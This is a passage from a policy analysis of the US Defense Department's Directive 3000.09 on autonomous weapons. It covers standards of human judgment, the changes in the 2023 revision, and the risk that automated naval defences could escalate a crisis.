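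Under the strictest version of meaningful human control, the commander could send the munition to search, but it would have to transmit what it found and wait for an operator's approval before attacking. That would rule out the mission if the enemy were jamming communications.

The ICRC's version would probably allow the attack, but with tighter conditions. According to the United Nations transcript of the 2026 talks, the ICRC wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. That would include a mobile air-defence radar but exclude a civilian airport's radar that the enemy army had taken over, which is military only by use. The American papers contain no such restriction, so a commander could include the airport radar if the attack were otherwise lawful. The ICRC also wanted to restore a reference to the number of engagements, which would matter if the commander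 released 20 munitions instead of one.

The two standards may also lead a commander to calculate civilian harm differently. Suppose intelligence reports five enemy radars in the square, each equally likely to be the first that the munition detects. Four stand in empty fields, and the fifth is beside a village, where a strike would probably kill 10 civilians. The expected loss from one launch is therefore 10 ÷ 5, or two deaths. The American papers seem to let the commander weigh that average against the value of destroying a radar. A commander who must control the effects of a specific attack would have more reason to consider the village radar separately and ask whether destroying it is worth 10 lives.

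If the answer is no, the commander can redraw the square to leave out the village. The American papers would often require this too, because forces must take feasible precautions even when the expected harm isn't excessive. The standards lead to different results only when redrawing the square would give up a real military advantage, for example if the village radar protects the enemy's headquarters.

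Suppose the two sides agree a ceasefire 10 minutes after launch. The United States wrote in 2018 that an attack on an authorised target may count as "unintended" if the situation has changed in this way. The directive's main protection against this is the time limit, which leaves at most 20 more minutes of danger. Some delegations in Geneva wanted people to keep the ability to act on their judgment for as long as a weapon operates, which in this case would require a way to recall the munition. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. That is a good reason to exempt air defences, but if the radio link works, there is plenty of time to recall a munition that circles for half an hour.

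Scharre infers from the 2023 directive that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and area. But the directive lets the commander's intentions determine how wide the limits are, so a two-day search of a 100-kilometre square would still count as bounded. If the limits were wide enough, the commander would know too little about what the weapon might encounter for the decision to launch to count as judgment. Neither the directive nor the ICRC sets a numerical threshold for this.

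### Would more human control mean better decisions?

The best argument for a flexible standard is that people often make poor decisions at the moment of firing. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations, concluded from recent battlefield experience that human control over the "trigger-pull" alone would not adequately protect civilians. It recommended a wider safety net of testing, policy and good targeting practice, judged by how many mistaken attacks forces avoid.

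*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes one such decision. In August 2009, Ramos's platoon of US Army Rangers was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos had air support, radios and elite troops, and a human made every decision.

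Ramos thinks that AI which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he would not let a machine make the decision in close ground combat, where a figure in a window could be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, which is close to Horowitz's view that autonomy is better suited to a cleaner battlefield. This supports varying the level of human judgment with the setting. However, Ramos would set a firm minimum level for close combat, which the directive does not do.

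The United States also argues that technology changes so fast that fixed standards could be obsolete soon after states agree on them. That may be true of a rule about a particular sensor or type of software, but a requirement that someone know roughly where a weapon will attack, and what else is there, would probably stay useful much longer.

### What would breach the standard?

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who determines it. The senior review partly settles who decides, at least for the weapons that need it, but what counts as appropriate is less clear. *Losing the Loop*, an INSS essay from the National Defense University, also finds that even with the directive, it is an open question how far people should stay involved as AI becomes more autonomous. It warns that people tend to doubt a tool less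 as it improves, so the boundary between human and machine decisions may blur gradually.

Like "appropriate," the legal terms "excessive" civilian harm and "feasible" precautions can't be reduced to a number, and the ICRC's own proposal has no numerical thresholds. But courts and military lawyers have argued about those legal terms in public for decades, which gives commanders cases to compare with their own. The Pentagon, by contrast, has published no decision that a weapon allowed too little judgment.

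Horowitz says that appropriate judgment requires an informed human decision before the use of force, so a weapon that activated itself and attacked without authorisation would clearly fail. So would one whose users had no idea what it might attack, because their decision would not be informed. Most other examples break a more specific rule. A drone with no limit on where it can search for targets breaks the rule on time and area, and one with a screen its operators can't understand breaks the rule on controls. It's much harder to think of a weapon that meets all the specific rules and still fails for lack of human judgment.

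A system with a human in the loop may be the best example of a weapon that works properly but is used with too little human judgment. If software recommends targets and an operator approves one every few seconds, the weapon may be accurate, the display clear, and every attack within its limits, yet the operator exercises what the 2018 paper described as little, if any, judgment. There is some evidence that this happens. The Lieber Institute article describes reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each person recommended by the Lavender targeting software, which had a reported error rate of 10%. The article notes that American doctrine differs markedly from the Israeli rules, but still treats Gaza as a challenge to the US position, because flexible human judgment can become automatic approval when there are too many targets. The host of ChinaTalk's interview with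 Horowitz likewise came away thinking that generals who trust their dashboards too much are a greater danger than killer drones.

A weapon whose operator reflexively presses a button would probably count as semi-autonomous, since the operator formally selects every target, and so it would be exempt from senior review. By contrast, a radar-hunting munition would need approval from three officials, even if its commander had spent an hour studying the search area before launching it. The Pentagon could answer much of the criticism by publishing a few hypothetical examples of weapons that fail the standard. The 2018 paper's reflexive operator is close to being such an example, but the paper does not specify how much time or information that operator would need to exercise judgment.

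## What did the 2023 revision change?

The Pentagon presented the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 as a modest update. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an article on an official Pentagon website, reported that the core of the policy was unchanged and quoted an unnamed official who called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Horowitz told reporters much the same, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch agreed that the new version kept the old one's basic structure and substance, but considered this a missed opportunity to fix the directive's weaknesses.

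The 2023 revision kept the central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment," word for word. But Hicks also approved quite a few substantive changes, some stricter and some looser. The table compares the Department of Defense's 2012 text, as amended in 2017, with its 2023 text.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Intended "timeframe" | Intended timeframe, "geographic area" and other relevant constraints | Tighter |
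| Weapon that can't keep to its limits | Stops, or "seeks" operator input | Stops, or "obtains" operator input | Slightly tighter |
| Risks to non-targets | No separate finding in the senior review | Design and concept of use must account for them | Tighter |
| AI | No reference to it | Must be consistent with the department's AI Ethical Principles | Tighter on paper, though the principles date from 2020 |
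| Weapons in service | Retesting when the system changes | Also monitoring for changes in environment, data and use | Tighter |
| Modified weapons | Approval for modifications that take a weapon outside the exempt classes | Also a new review if an approved weapon changes substantially | Tighter |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, not a class or type of target | Tighter |
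| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" performance | To give "sufficient confidence" in performance | Looser |
| Supervised defence of crewed platforms and staffed bases | Exempt if onboard or static | Also exempt if networked | Looser |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Senior review | Exempt against materiel targets | Looser |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms after losing communications | Must not select new targets | No specific rule | Looser |
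| Waiver of senior review | Does not cover the legal review | No such exception | Looser, though a separate duty of legal review remains |
| Requests for a waiver | Two under secretaries "and" the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Any one of three under secretaries "or" the Vice Chairman | Looser |
| Unintended engagement | Force "resulting in damage" to unintended targets | Force "against" unintended targets | Disputed |
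| Operator | "Human operator" | "Operator", defined as a person | Disputed, probably none |
| People as targets of supervised defences | Exemption excludes "selecting humans as targets" | Exemption covers only "materiel targets" | Little or none |
| Military reviewer | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice Chairman | One rank lower |

### Where the rules became stricter

The 2023 revision requires a weapon to stay inside the area the commander intended, as well as within a time limit. The 2012 text set only the time limit, which restricts how far a weapon can travel but can still leave it a very large area. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour for an hour, for example, could reach any point in a circle of about 31,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Belgium. Human Rights Watch, which disliked much of the revision, called the geographic limit a positive development.

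The change from "seek" to "obtain" closes a small gap. On a very literal reading of the old rule, a drone that exceeded its time limit could request instructions from its operator and continue the engagement without receiving any.

The revision also expanded the senior review, from five findings to seven before formal development and from six to seven before fielding. Both stages gained a finding on AI, and the review before development also gained one on risks to non-targets. Scharre considers the finding on non-targets important because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they might attack something other than the intended target. In 2012 officials could have raised this risk under the findings on failures or on the law, but no finding required them to consider how a weapon's targeting logic and its planned use would work together.

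The 2023 revision incorporates five principles requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. This is a smaller change than it appears, because the Secretary of Defense had already adopted the principles in February 2020. Horowitz explained that autonomous weapons would have to follow them "like any system that uses artificial intelligence". As Scharre notes, it had been unclear how the principles and the directive related to each other, and the 2023 text clarifies this.

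The revision also requires designers to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. Scharre connects this requirement with deep learning, which took off in 2012 and often produces systems whose workings are hard to explain. How demanding the requirement is depends on who counts as "relevant personnel". If an engineer's explanation is enough, the crew launching the weapon may understand much less.

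The revision made the rules for testing weapons already in service broader but less specific. The 2012 text required new tests after a change to the weapon, and the 2023 text adds a duty to monitor the weapon's surroundings. Scharre points out that the testing rules now apply however a military service buys its weapons, including through routes that would normally involve little oversight from the Secretary's office. The 2012 text prescribed regression tests, which look for faults introduced by a software change, and "integrated" testing of each new operating state. The 2023 text instead calls for "appropriate and tailored" tests as instructed by the Pentagon's operational test director. Scharre welcomes this flexibility because the technology changes so quickly. The change also makes the rule more dependent on the director having enough staff to give those instructions.

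The rule on modified weapons wasn't entirely new either. The 2012 text already told combatant commanders not to allow unapproved modifications that would take a weapon outside the exempt classes, but it did not address changes to an autonomous weapon that had already passed senior review. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, emphasises that the directive now explicitly requires review if an update makes a weapon autonomous, even if that weapon has been in use for years. Human Rights Watch thought the new rules might answer an old criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because they had entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft. The 2023 text also extends the services' duty of legal review to the "modification" of a weapon, a word missing from the equivalent paragraph in 2012.

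### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

Scharre calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure", and Human Rights Watch calls it weaker. They are clearly right about the wording. If a weapon fails, a service that had to ensure it worked has no excuse, but a service that only needed sufficient confidence can say its confidence was reasonable.

Human Rights Watch, crediting Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, adds that the phrase appears six times in the 2023 text and never in the 2012 text. The count is correct but slightly misleading, because four of the six uses are in the new monitoring duties, which did not replace anything stricter, and only one directly replaced "ensure". Section 3, on testing, still opens with the aim "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. The 2023 text therefore contains both standards, and a tester who wanted to apply the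 stricter one could cite section 3.

Human Rights Watch also reads the new sentence as suggesting that a weapon will be robust enough as long as the service carries out the tests. The old sentence was worse in this respect because it stated that the tests, training and doctrine "will ensure" a sufficiently robust weapon, which no affordable number of trials could guarantee. The new wording is easier to satisfy, but it also describes more accurately what testing can achieve.

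Two other changes softened the testing standard. The 2012 text required weapons to function against "adaptive adversaries" without qualification, while the 2023 text adds that these adversaries take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". A military service could now argue that a countermeasure it failed to foresee was unrealistic. The glossary also now defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels.

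*Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an article on the revision's implications for international talks, argues that this explanation of "minimize" sets a higher bar. Its reasoning is that the law of war generally tolerates honest and reasonable accidents, while the directive now accepts only those within acceptable levels. But this compares the 2023 text with the law, not with the 2012 version, which left "minimize" undefined. Most readers would have taken the word to mean making failures as rare as possible. Compared with that, "acceptable levels" is a lower bar, or at best the same one.

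### More supervised weapons without senior review

The 2012 text's exemption for supervised defences covered the "onboard" defence of crewed platforms and the "static" defence of staffed installations. Scharre reads this as requiring the weapon to be in the same place as people. The wording supports him for ships, because a launcher on another vessel is not onboard, but it is less explicit for bases, where a launcher several kilometres away could still be part of a static defence. The 2023 text removes the doubt by exempting networked defence in both cases.

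The 2023 revision added an exemption from senior approval for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre's example is a supervised weapon such as Aegis, which no longer needs that approval when it is on an uncrewed vessel.

Kallenborn, the George Mason University fellow, told Breaking Defense that in this exemption "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and protects itself with an autonomous cannon. If it wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight the tanks, and nobody would have needed senior approval to give it the cannon.

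The wording covers Kallenborn's example as long as an operator supervises the cannon and can stop it. The tanks do not have to attack first, or even notice the robot, because the drafters kept the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks for crewed platforms but did not repeat it for uncrewed ones.

### The missing rule on lost communications

The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as armed drones, to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. The 2023 text omits this rule. Garamone's official account does not mention the omission, and neither do Human Rights Watch or Scharre, who covered only the changes he considered most significant.

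The omission matters less than it may seem. A drone intended to find new targets when its radio link fails has an autonomous mode, so under the 2023 text it needs senior review unless another exemption applies. The 2012 rule had a similar effect. It was a condition of the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, so a drone that didn't meet it lost that exemption, but the three senior officials could still approve it. The drafters may have thought the rule redundant after clarifying that any intended autonomous mode triggers a review.

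The 2012 directive required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that they would not select and engage new targets if they lost contact with the operator. The 2023 revision dropped this requirement, which was not quite redundant because it also covered unintended behaviour. Suppose a drone is following a truck its operator marked when jamming cuts the link. The drone loses sight of the truck and strikes a similar-looking delivery van. Under the 2023 text, the drone is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review because its makers never meant it to choose a new target. The 2012 rule gave its engineers a specific duty to prevent this mistake, and testers could have checked for it by cutting the link during a trial. Now engineers must make such mistakes acceptably rare, as with any other failure.

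The directive has a similar gap for supervised weapons. Breaking Defense concluded that under the new exemption for networked defence, a weapon may still fire when the network has failed, the remote operator can't see what is happening, and no supervisor is on site. That could save lives if an enemy jammed the network before a missile attack, or kill people if the weapon fired in error. The 2023 text does not expressly permit this, but no clause requires a weapon to hold fire when its supervisor loses contact. A supervised weapon must be "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene", and one could argue that a weapon without a working link no longer fits that description, although the definition concerns the weapon's design.

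The old rule on lost communications would not have covered a supervised gun on an uncrewed boat, because it applied only to semi-autonomous weapons. But under the 2012 directive, the gun would have needed approval from three senior officials, who could have asked what it would do if it lost its link. The 2023 revision removed that review and did not add a rule to replace it.

### What happened to the legal review

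Both versions let the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the senior review in an emergency. The 2012 text made one exception, for "the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 text drops that exception, and its waiver covers all the requirements in section 4, including the findings that lawyers have completed their reviews.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) concluded that, because of the waiver, the legal review was effectively the only binding requirement on a weapon's design. That was an overstatement, because the old waiver applied to the conditions for senior approval, while the general testing rules were in another part of the directive. Even so, the exception for legal review guaranteed that at least one check from the senior review would still apply in any emergency.

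The Pentagon can't use the new waiver to skip legal review altogether. Paragraph 2.9.c, which the waiver doesn't cover, separately requires the services to ensure that lawyers review the weapons they intend to acquire or modify. Under the revised paragraph, legal reviews "must", rather than "should", address whether a weapon is consistent with domestic and international law.

A waiver can now remove the guarantee that a lawyer from outside the service will be involved. The 2012 directive left in place, even after a waiver, a legal review that the service had to coordinate with the department's General Counsel. Paragraph 2.9.c of the 2023 text does not mention the General Counsel, who has a role in judging the legality of particular weapons only when they are submitted for senior approval. After a waiver, the service's own lawyers might therefore be the only ones to review the weapon, unless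 another Pentagon policy required more. Scharre noticed that a single official can now request a waiver, but he does not discuss the lost exception for legal review. The 2023 text also replaces urgent "military operational need" with urgent "military need", which may be slightly broader.

### Disputed words

The most suspicious reading of the revision is that changing "human operator" to "operator" could allow operators that are not human. Scharre dismisses the fear of "bots controlling bots" because the glossary defines an operator as "a person". *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive* argues that the new wording does leave room for this, because in law a "person" can be a company, and a company can make decisions through AI.

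A weapon is semi-autonomous when an operator selects its targets, so if software could be the operator, a weapon that took its targets from software would be exempt from senior review. But the 2012 text already defined an operator as "a person who operates a weapon system", so the word "human" was redundant and removing it changed nothing. The 2023 text also requires the services to train operators to exercise *human* judgment, which would make little sense if an operator could be a company. Scharre's argument is stronger, although keeping the word would have avoided the dispute.

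The same article objects to a phrase the drafters added to the senior review's first finding. Officials now check that a design allows human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". The article warns that forces could later use the weapon in ways nobody envisioned. That could happen, but officials can hardly assess every possible use, and Scharre is right that a weapon's safety and lawfulness depend on how forces use it. Under both versions, combatant commanders must also use weapons consistently with their design, testing and approval.

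Human Rights Watch's main complaint about the definitions is that the new definition of "unintended engagement" is too narrow. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not intend to target, while the new one covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the directive no longer guards against weapons that harm civilians by damaging civilian infrastructure. At a briefing for civil society groups, a Pentagon official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition to anything the weapon targeted by mistake.

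Both sides are partly right. The new definition of an unintended engagement is broader because it no longer requires damage. A missile that dives at a fishing boat and misses counts under the new definition but did not under the old one. The new definition is narrower for incidental damage, but less so than Human Rights Watch suggests, because both versions include "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". The revision removes incidental damage that the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent would all permit.

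The revision also removed several references to "control", a word the United States has repeatedly objected to in international talks. The 2012 text warned of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the 2023 text mostly refers to such parties "interfering" with it. The official said that the drafters made the change partly for technical accuracy and partly because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch has good reason to link the change to the diplomatic dispute. But the new wording arguably covers more kinds of hacking, since an intruder can interfere with a weapon without taking it over. The directive still uses "control" where it matters most for classification, defining a weapon as semi-autonomous only if "operator control is retained" over the selection of targets.

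Human Rights Watch also noted that the revision replaced "shall", which indicates an obligation, with "will". The official attributed the change to the Pentagon's style guide, which forbids "shall". The texts support this explanation, because the 2012 version used both words for its requirements and both versions state that the senior officials "must" approve a weapon.

Scharre considers the change in the exemption's wording from "selecting humans as targets" to "materiel targets" a simplification that leaves the substance the same. That is almost exactly right, though the new exemption may be slightly narrower, because a building is neither a human nor, in ordinary usage, materiel. A system that intercepts attacks would have little reason to fire at buildings anyway. Both versions subject autonomous attacks on people to senior review rather than banning them.

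### Was it only a clarification?

Much of the revision was clarification, including the flow chart, the instructions on where to send a request, and the definitions of "fielding" and "formal development". But the limit on area, the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and the altered waiver each changed what the Pentagon may do. Horowitz told reporters that the directive "doesn't change the approval requirements". That is true in that three senior officials still decide, but the revision added some weapons to the set that needs their approval and removed others.

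Human Rights Watch was more concerned about what stayed the same. The directive still applies only to the Department of Defense, not to the Central Intelligence Agency, for example, which has played an active role in using armed drones. It also still excludes cyber capabilities, as it did in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the new version was "not a policy of self-restraint" and did nothing to curb the spread of these weapons.

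Even the changes that only clarified the old policy may have had a considerable effect. Klare thought the new version gave commanders and project managers a "green light", because they could now see which criteria they had to meet. Kahn and Horowitz both believed that some people in the Pentagon had misread the original as a barrier to autonomous weapons. If so, explaining how to get a weapon approved may have encouraged such weapons more than any of the new exemptions did.

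## Does the directive restrain autonomy that could escalate a conflict?

The Department of Defense's directive restrains some autonomy that could start or widen a conflict without a human decision to do so. But it mainly addresses weapons that attack the wrong target, and a weapon can also start a conflict by attacking the kind of target it was designed to attack. Since 2023 the department has been able to put supervised automatic weapons on uncrewed boats without senior approval. This could matter most in a crisis, when rival navies are close together and neither government has decided to fight.

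### The fear of a "flash war"

In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Scharre compared the danger to automated stock trading. Trading programs act within milliseconds, too fast for people to intervene, which has led to "flash crashes". He wondered whether there could also be a "flash war", in which machines interact so fast that people struggle to control the escalation.

Autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict even if every machine follows its instructions correctly. One side might automate its defences because the other side's missiles are fast, and the other side might then automate to keep up. During a crisis, one side's machine could fire at something it classifies as a threat. The rival's machine would detect the shot and fire back, and the first machine would classify the return fire as a further attack. A stock exchange can suspend trading when prices fall too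 fast, which gives people time to think, but nobody has the authority to suspend both sides' weapons.

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) calls escalation "accidental" if it follows an accident or unplanned incident, and "inadvertent" if a planned action has unanticipated consequences. Its example of accidental escalation is the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when American forces misread bad weather and false radar returns as a torpedo boat attack. The mistake helped bring the United States into direct war with North Vietnam. Its example of inadvertent escalation is Germany's march through Belgium in 1914, which brought Britain into the First World War. Better testing can prevent some accidents, but it does little to prevent a planned action from provoking a rival.

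People close to the Pentagon share the concern. In *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green warned that weapons choosing their own targets could have "unanticipated interactions with the environment or adversary systems". A US government commission on AI expected such weapons to bring military and even humanitarian benefits. But the Arms Control Association noted that, deep in its 756-page report, the commission also warned that unchecked global use of these weapons could cause unintended escalation.

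CNAS accepts that few major wars have grown out of close encounters between ships or aircraft. It thinks the risk between the United States and China is higher than that record suggests, because the two countries disagree about whose waters the encounters would be in and their militaries have often not been talking to each other. Missiles also give a large advantage to the navy that lands the first effective attack, so an admiral who suspects that an attack has begun has a strong reason not to wait for an explanation.

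### Would militaries give up that much control?

Horowitz makes the best-known sceptical argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Predictions of disaster, he writes, often assume that armed forces will act against their own obvious interests. Militaries want their systems to work, and a system with large safety flaws does not work well. They like full control over their weapons, especially the most destructive. Leaders also want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates. And people make mistakes too, particularly when tired, angry or badly trained.

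The article is mostly about nuclear weapons, and Horowitz cites US nuclear policy as evidence of caution. For conventional weapons, the obvious evidence of caution is Directive 3000.09, which he credited in 2022 with establishing a commitment to human judgment. Harvard's Belfer Center predicts that if China blockaded Taiwan, senior American policymakers would limit the use of autonomous weapons because of the risk of escalation and because advanced AI models are opaque.

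The argument is convincing for weapons that behave erratically, since captains don't want guns that fire at random, but much less so for weapons that work reliably. A crew that has seen its automatic defence stop every missile in trials has good reason to trust it, but could still be wrong about what will happen when that system encounters a rival's autonomous boat.

Horowitz's own theory allows for a period in which caution fails. He describes three stages in adopting a technology. In the first, people overestimate it and stop checking it for mistakes, as happened with Patriot in 2003. Then disappointment makes them trust it too little, even as it improves. Their expectations match what it can do only once they have experience with it. A military that fields autonomous weapons during the first stage may want control as much as ever but wrongly believe it has it.

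Competition also weakens the case for reluctance. CNAS expects the United States and China to attack each other's communications in a war, which would disable weapons that need a radio link. It also thinks any self-imposed limits on lethal autonomy would probably not survive large-scale combat. This is compatible with the Belfer Center's forecast, which concerns a blockade, but a blockade can turn into a war, and the commander would then want the autonomous weapons ready. The Pentagon is preparing to have them. According to CSIS, its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced Replicator, began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the department requested roughly $54 billion for it for 2027.

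American caution would only partly reduce the risk of a flash war, because the risk also depends on what the other side automates. Horowitz suspects that countries less sure of surviving a nuclear attack, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted by automation.

### How the directive restrains escalation

A drone that hunts for ships by itself can't normally enter service until three senior officials have approved it twice. One of them is the Under Secretary for Policy, whose office handles strategy and relations with other governments. The working group that supports them includes the Joint Staff's strategy and plans directorate. None of the findings the officials must make is about whether a weapon might provoke a rival, but they could probably refuse one for that reason, since they can weigh the department's wider interests.

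The limits on time and area also help prevent escalation by keeping weapons apart. If a commander confines a drone to a patch of sea 50 kilometres from a disputed island, it is unlikely to meet the rival's patrols near the island. But a commander who wants to show strength may set the limits so that the drone patrols right beside the island.

Operators must also have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. The AI principles call for systems that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences". Those consequences would include an unwanted war, so this is probably the closest the directive comes to a rule against escalation. But the principle is very general and covers only AI. It may not apply to an automatic gun that follows a few fixed rules, even though such a gun could fire the first shot in a conflict.

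Rules of engagement could do more to limit escalation than any of these provisions, because a government can tighten them overnight. In a crisis, it could order its ships to keep automatic modes off whenever a rival's vessel is within 20 kilometres. The directive requires people to follow the applicable rules when using weapons, but leaves others to write them.

The duty to minimise unintended engagements does not cover a rival's reaction to an intended one. Suppose a captain switches on an automatic defence against approaching drones, and it shoots down one that was only taking photographs. The drone's owner retaliates. Under the glossary, this was not an unintended engagement, because the captain meant the weapon to fire at approaching drones. The directive therefore guards against much accidental escalation but very little inadvertent escalation.

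### Where the restraint runs out

The exemptions and exclusions also remove several likely causes of escalation from senior review, or from the directive altogether.

| Possible trigger in a crisis | Treatment under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| An autonomous attack drone hits the wrong ship | Senior review, testing, and limits on time and area |
| A supervised defence shoots down a rival's drone | Testing and legal review, but usually no senior review |
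| An autonomous jammer disrupts a rival's radar | Testing and legal review, but no senior review or required supervision |
| Planning software recommends a provocative move | Outside the directive, unless the software counts as part of a weapon |
| An autonomous cyber tool enters a sensitive network | Outside the directive |
| An unarmed autonomous boat imitates a warship | Outside the directive |

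Scharre's comparison with stock trading best fits the fastest defences, which are largely exempt from senior review because a person could not react in time. That is a good reason to let the machine fire, but a weaker reason to skip the review, which takes place long before any battle and would not slow the weapon down. The review could make officials think about how the defence would behave near a nervous rival.

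Jamming can be alarming even though it does no physical damage. CNAS expects both the United States and China to concentrate on paralysing each other's command systems early in a war, so a navy whose radar suddenly goes blank might conclude that missiles are on the way. Jamming can also cut off the rival's supervisors from their own machines, which then do whatever they were programmed to do without a link. CNAS recommends that the two countries agree not to disrupt the navigation sensors and communications of each other's uncrewed craft.

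Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green worried that an autonomous cyber tool might "stumble into" an adversary's strategic military networks during a crisis. The adversary might then think someone was trying to disable its nuclear forces. Unarmed boats can also be a risk. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that using autonomous boats for deception could be destabilising in the South China Sea. An opponent can't always tell that such a boat is unarmed.

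None of the senior reviewers' findings covers how an enemy would respond to a weapon that worked as intended, or whether the weapon's presence would give either side a reason to shoot first. Testing has to allow for "possible adversary actions", and the analysis of emergent behaviour could in principle extend to simulated encounters with foreign systems. In context, though, these provisions concern whether the weapon will keep working when an enemy jams or deceives it.

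### Two uncrewed vessels in disputed waters

In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed American boat is patrolling near an island that another country claims. It has a gun, a few missiles, and an automatic self-defence mode. A supervisor on shore watches six such boats and can stop any of them from firing. A similar foreign boat is 12 kilometres away.

Paragraph 1.2.d.(3) of the 2023 text exempts this defence from senior review if it fires only at materiel targets. The exemption is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks, as the one for crewed ships in paragraph 1.2.d.(2) is.

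How much the missing condition matters depends on how fast the threat is moving. An object at distance *d* and constant speed *v* arrives after *d* ÷ *v*. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers 12 kilometres in

12,000 ÷ 300 = 40 seconds.

The supervisor has only part of that time. If the boat needs 10 seconds to detect and classify the missile and send a picture ashore, and its interceptor needs another 10 seconds to reach a safe distance, the supervisor has 20 seconds left. The same assumptions apply to the other threats in the table.

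| Threat detected at 12 km | Speed | Time to arrival | Time left for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic missile | 900 m/s | 13 seconds | None |
| Subsonic missile | 300 m/s | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Small drone | 50 m/s | 4 minutes | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Fast boat | 20 m/s | 10 minutes | 9 minutes 40 seconds |

The machine has to be ready to fire by itself against either missile. A supervisor with 20 seconds could stop an obvious mistake but would hardly have time to call a superior. Against the small drone or the fast boat, a person has enough time to assess the situation and decide. The exemption for uncrewed boats covers all four cases, including the two in which automatic fire is convenient but not necessary.

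Now suppose the foreign boat launches a small drone to photograph the American one. The American boat broadcasts a warning, gets no reply, and is programmed to fire at any drone that comes within 2 kilometres. Its supervisor has had more than three minutes to intervene but is dealing with an alarm on another boat. The gun destroys the drone. Ten seconds later the foreign boat, which is programmed to treat gunfire nearby as an attack, launches a missile. The American boat takes another 10 seconds to classify the missile, then fires an interceptor at it and a missile at the foreign boat. The American missile takes 40 seconds to cover the 12 kilometres, so it hits the foreign boat one minute after the first shot.

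Nobody chose this exchange, and neither machine malfunctioned. The last missile arguably fell within the exemption, because the directive does not define "defending" and destroying a launcher that may fire again is a familiar form of defence. A Pentagon lawyer could reasonably object that the missile was retaliation and therefore not exempt.

Some of the directive's other rules might have helped. A commander could have kept the boat farther from the island, and rules of engagement could have forbidden automatic fire at a single drone. The directive's definition of a supervised weapon also requires that operators be able to stop an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". In a tense crisis even one shot may be unacceptable, so one could argue that a weapon isn't properly supervised, and so isn't exempt, if its supervisor can't stop the first shot. But most readers would take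 "damage" to mean physical damage rather than diplomatic effects.

After the first minute, people would have to make decisions with poor information. CNAS points out that outsiders can't readily verify whether an uncrewed craft is acting autonomously or what rules it follows when threatened. The foreign admiral would not know whether the first shot came from an American officer or a program. If the United States apologized and blamed the software, it would have trouble proving the claim, and it would have just as much reason to make that claim after a deliberate attack.

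A clash between uncrewed vessels might go no further, because nobody has died. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft collided with an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and caused it to crash, and no war followed. CNAS suggests that uncrewed craft can be a stabilising "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, letting governments show resolve at lower stakes. But that protection disappears if the foreign vessel has a crew, and the exemption's restriction to materiel targets does not clearly rule out attacks on crewed vessels.

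Restoring the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks would deal with the slow drone but not the missile, which would require the two countries to act together. CNAS proposes standard signals for uncrewed craft, a way to indicate that an operator has lost control of one, and possibly zones that armed craft would avoid. Horowitz suggests an agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which reduced but did not end collisions between the American and Soviet navies. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a tabletop game that CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, ran to test such measures. CNAS concluded that the United States could benefit from adopting them even if China refused, although either side might abandon them in a full-blown crisis.

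### RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes the best-known wargame of such a conflict. RAND, a research organisation with a long history of military gaming, set the game in a future where China was the dominant power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the question was whether things can escalate at machine speeds if machines make decisions at those speeds.

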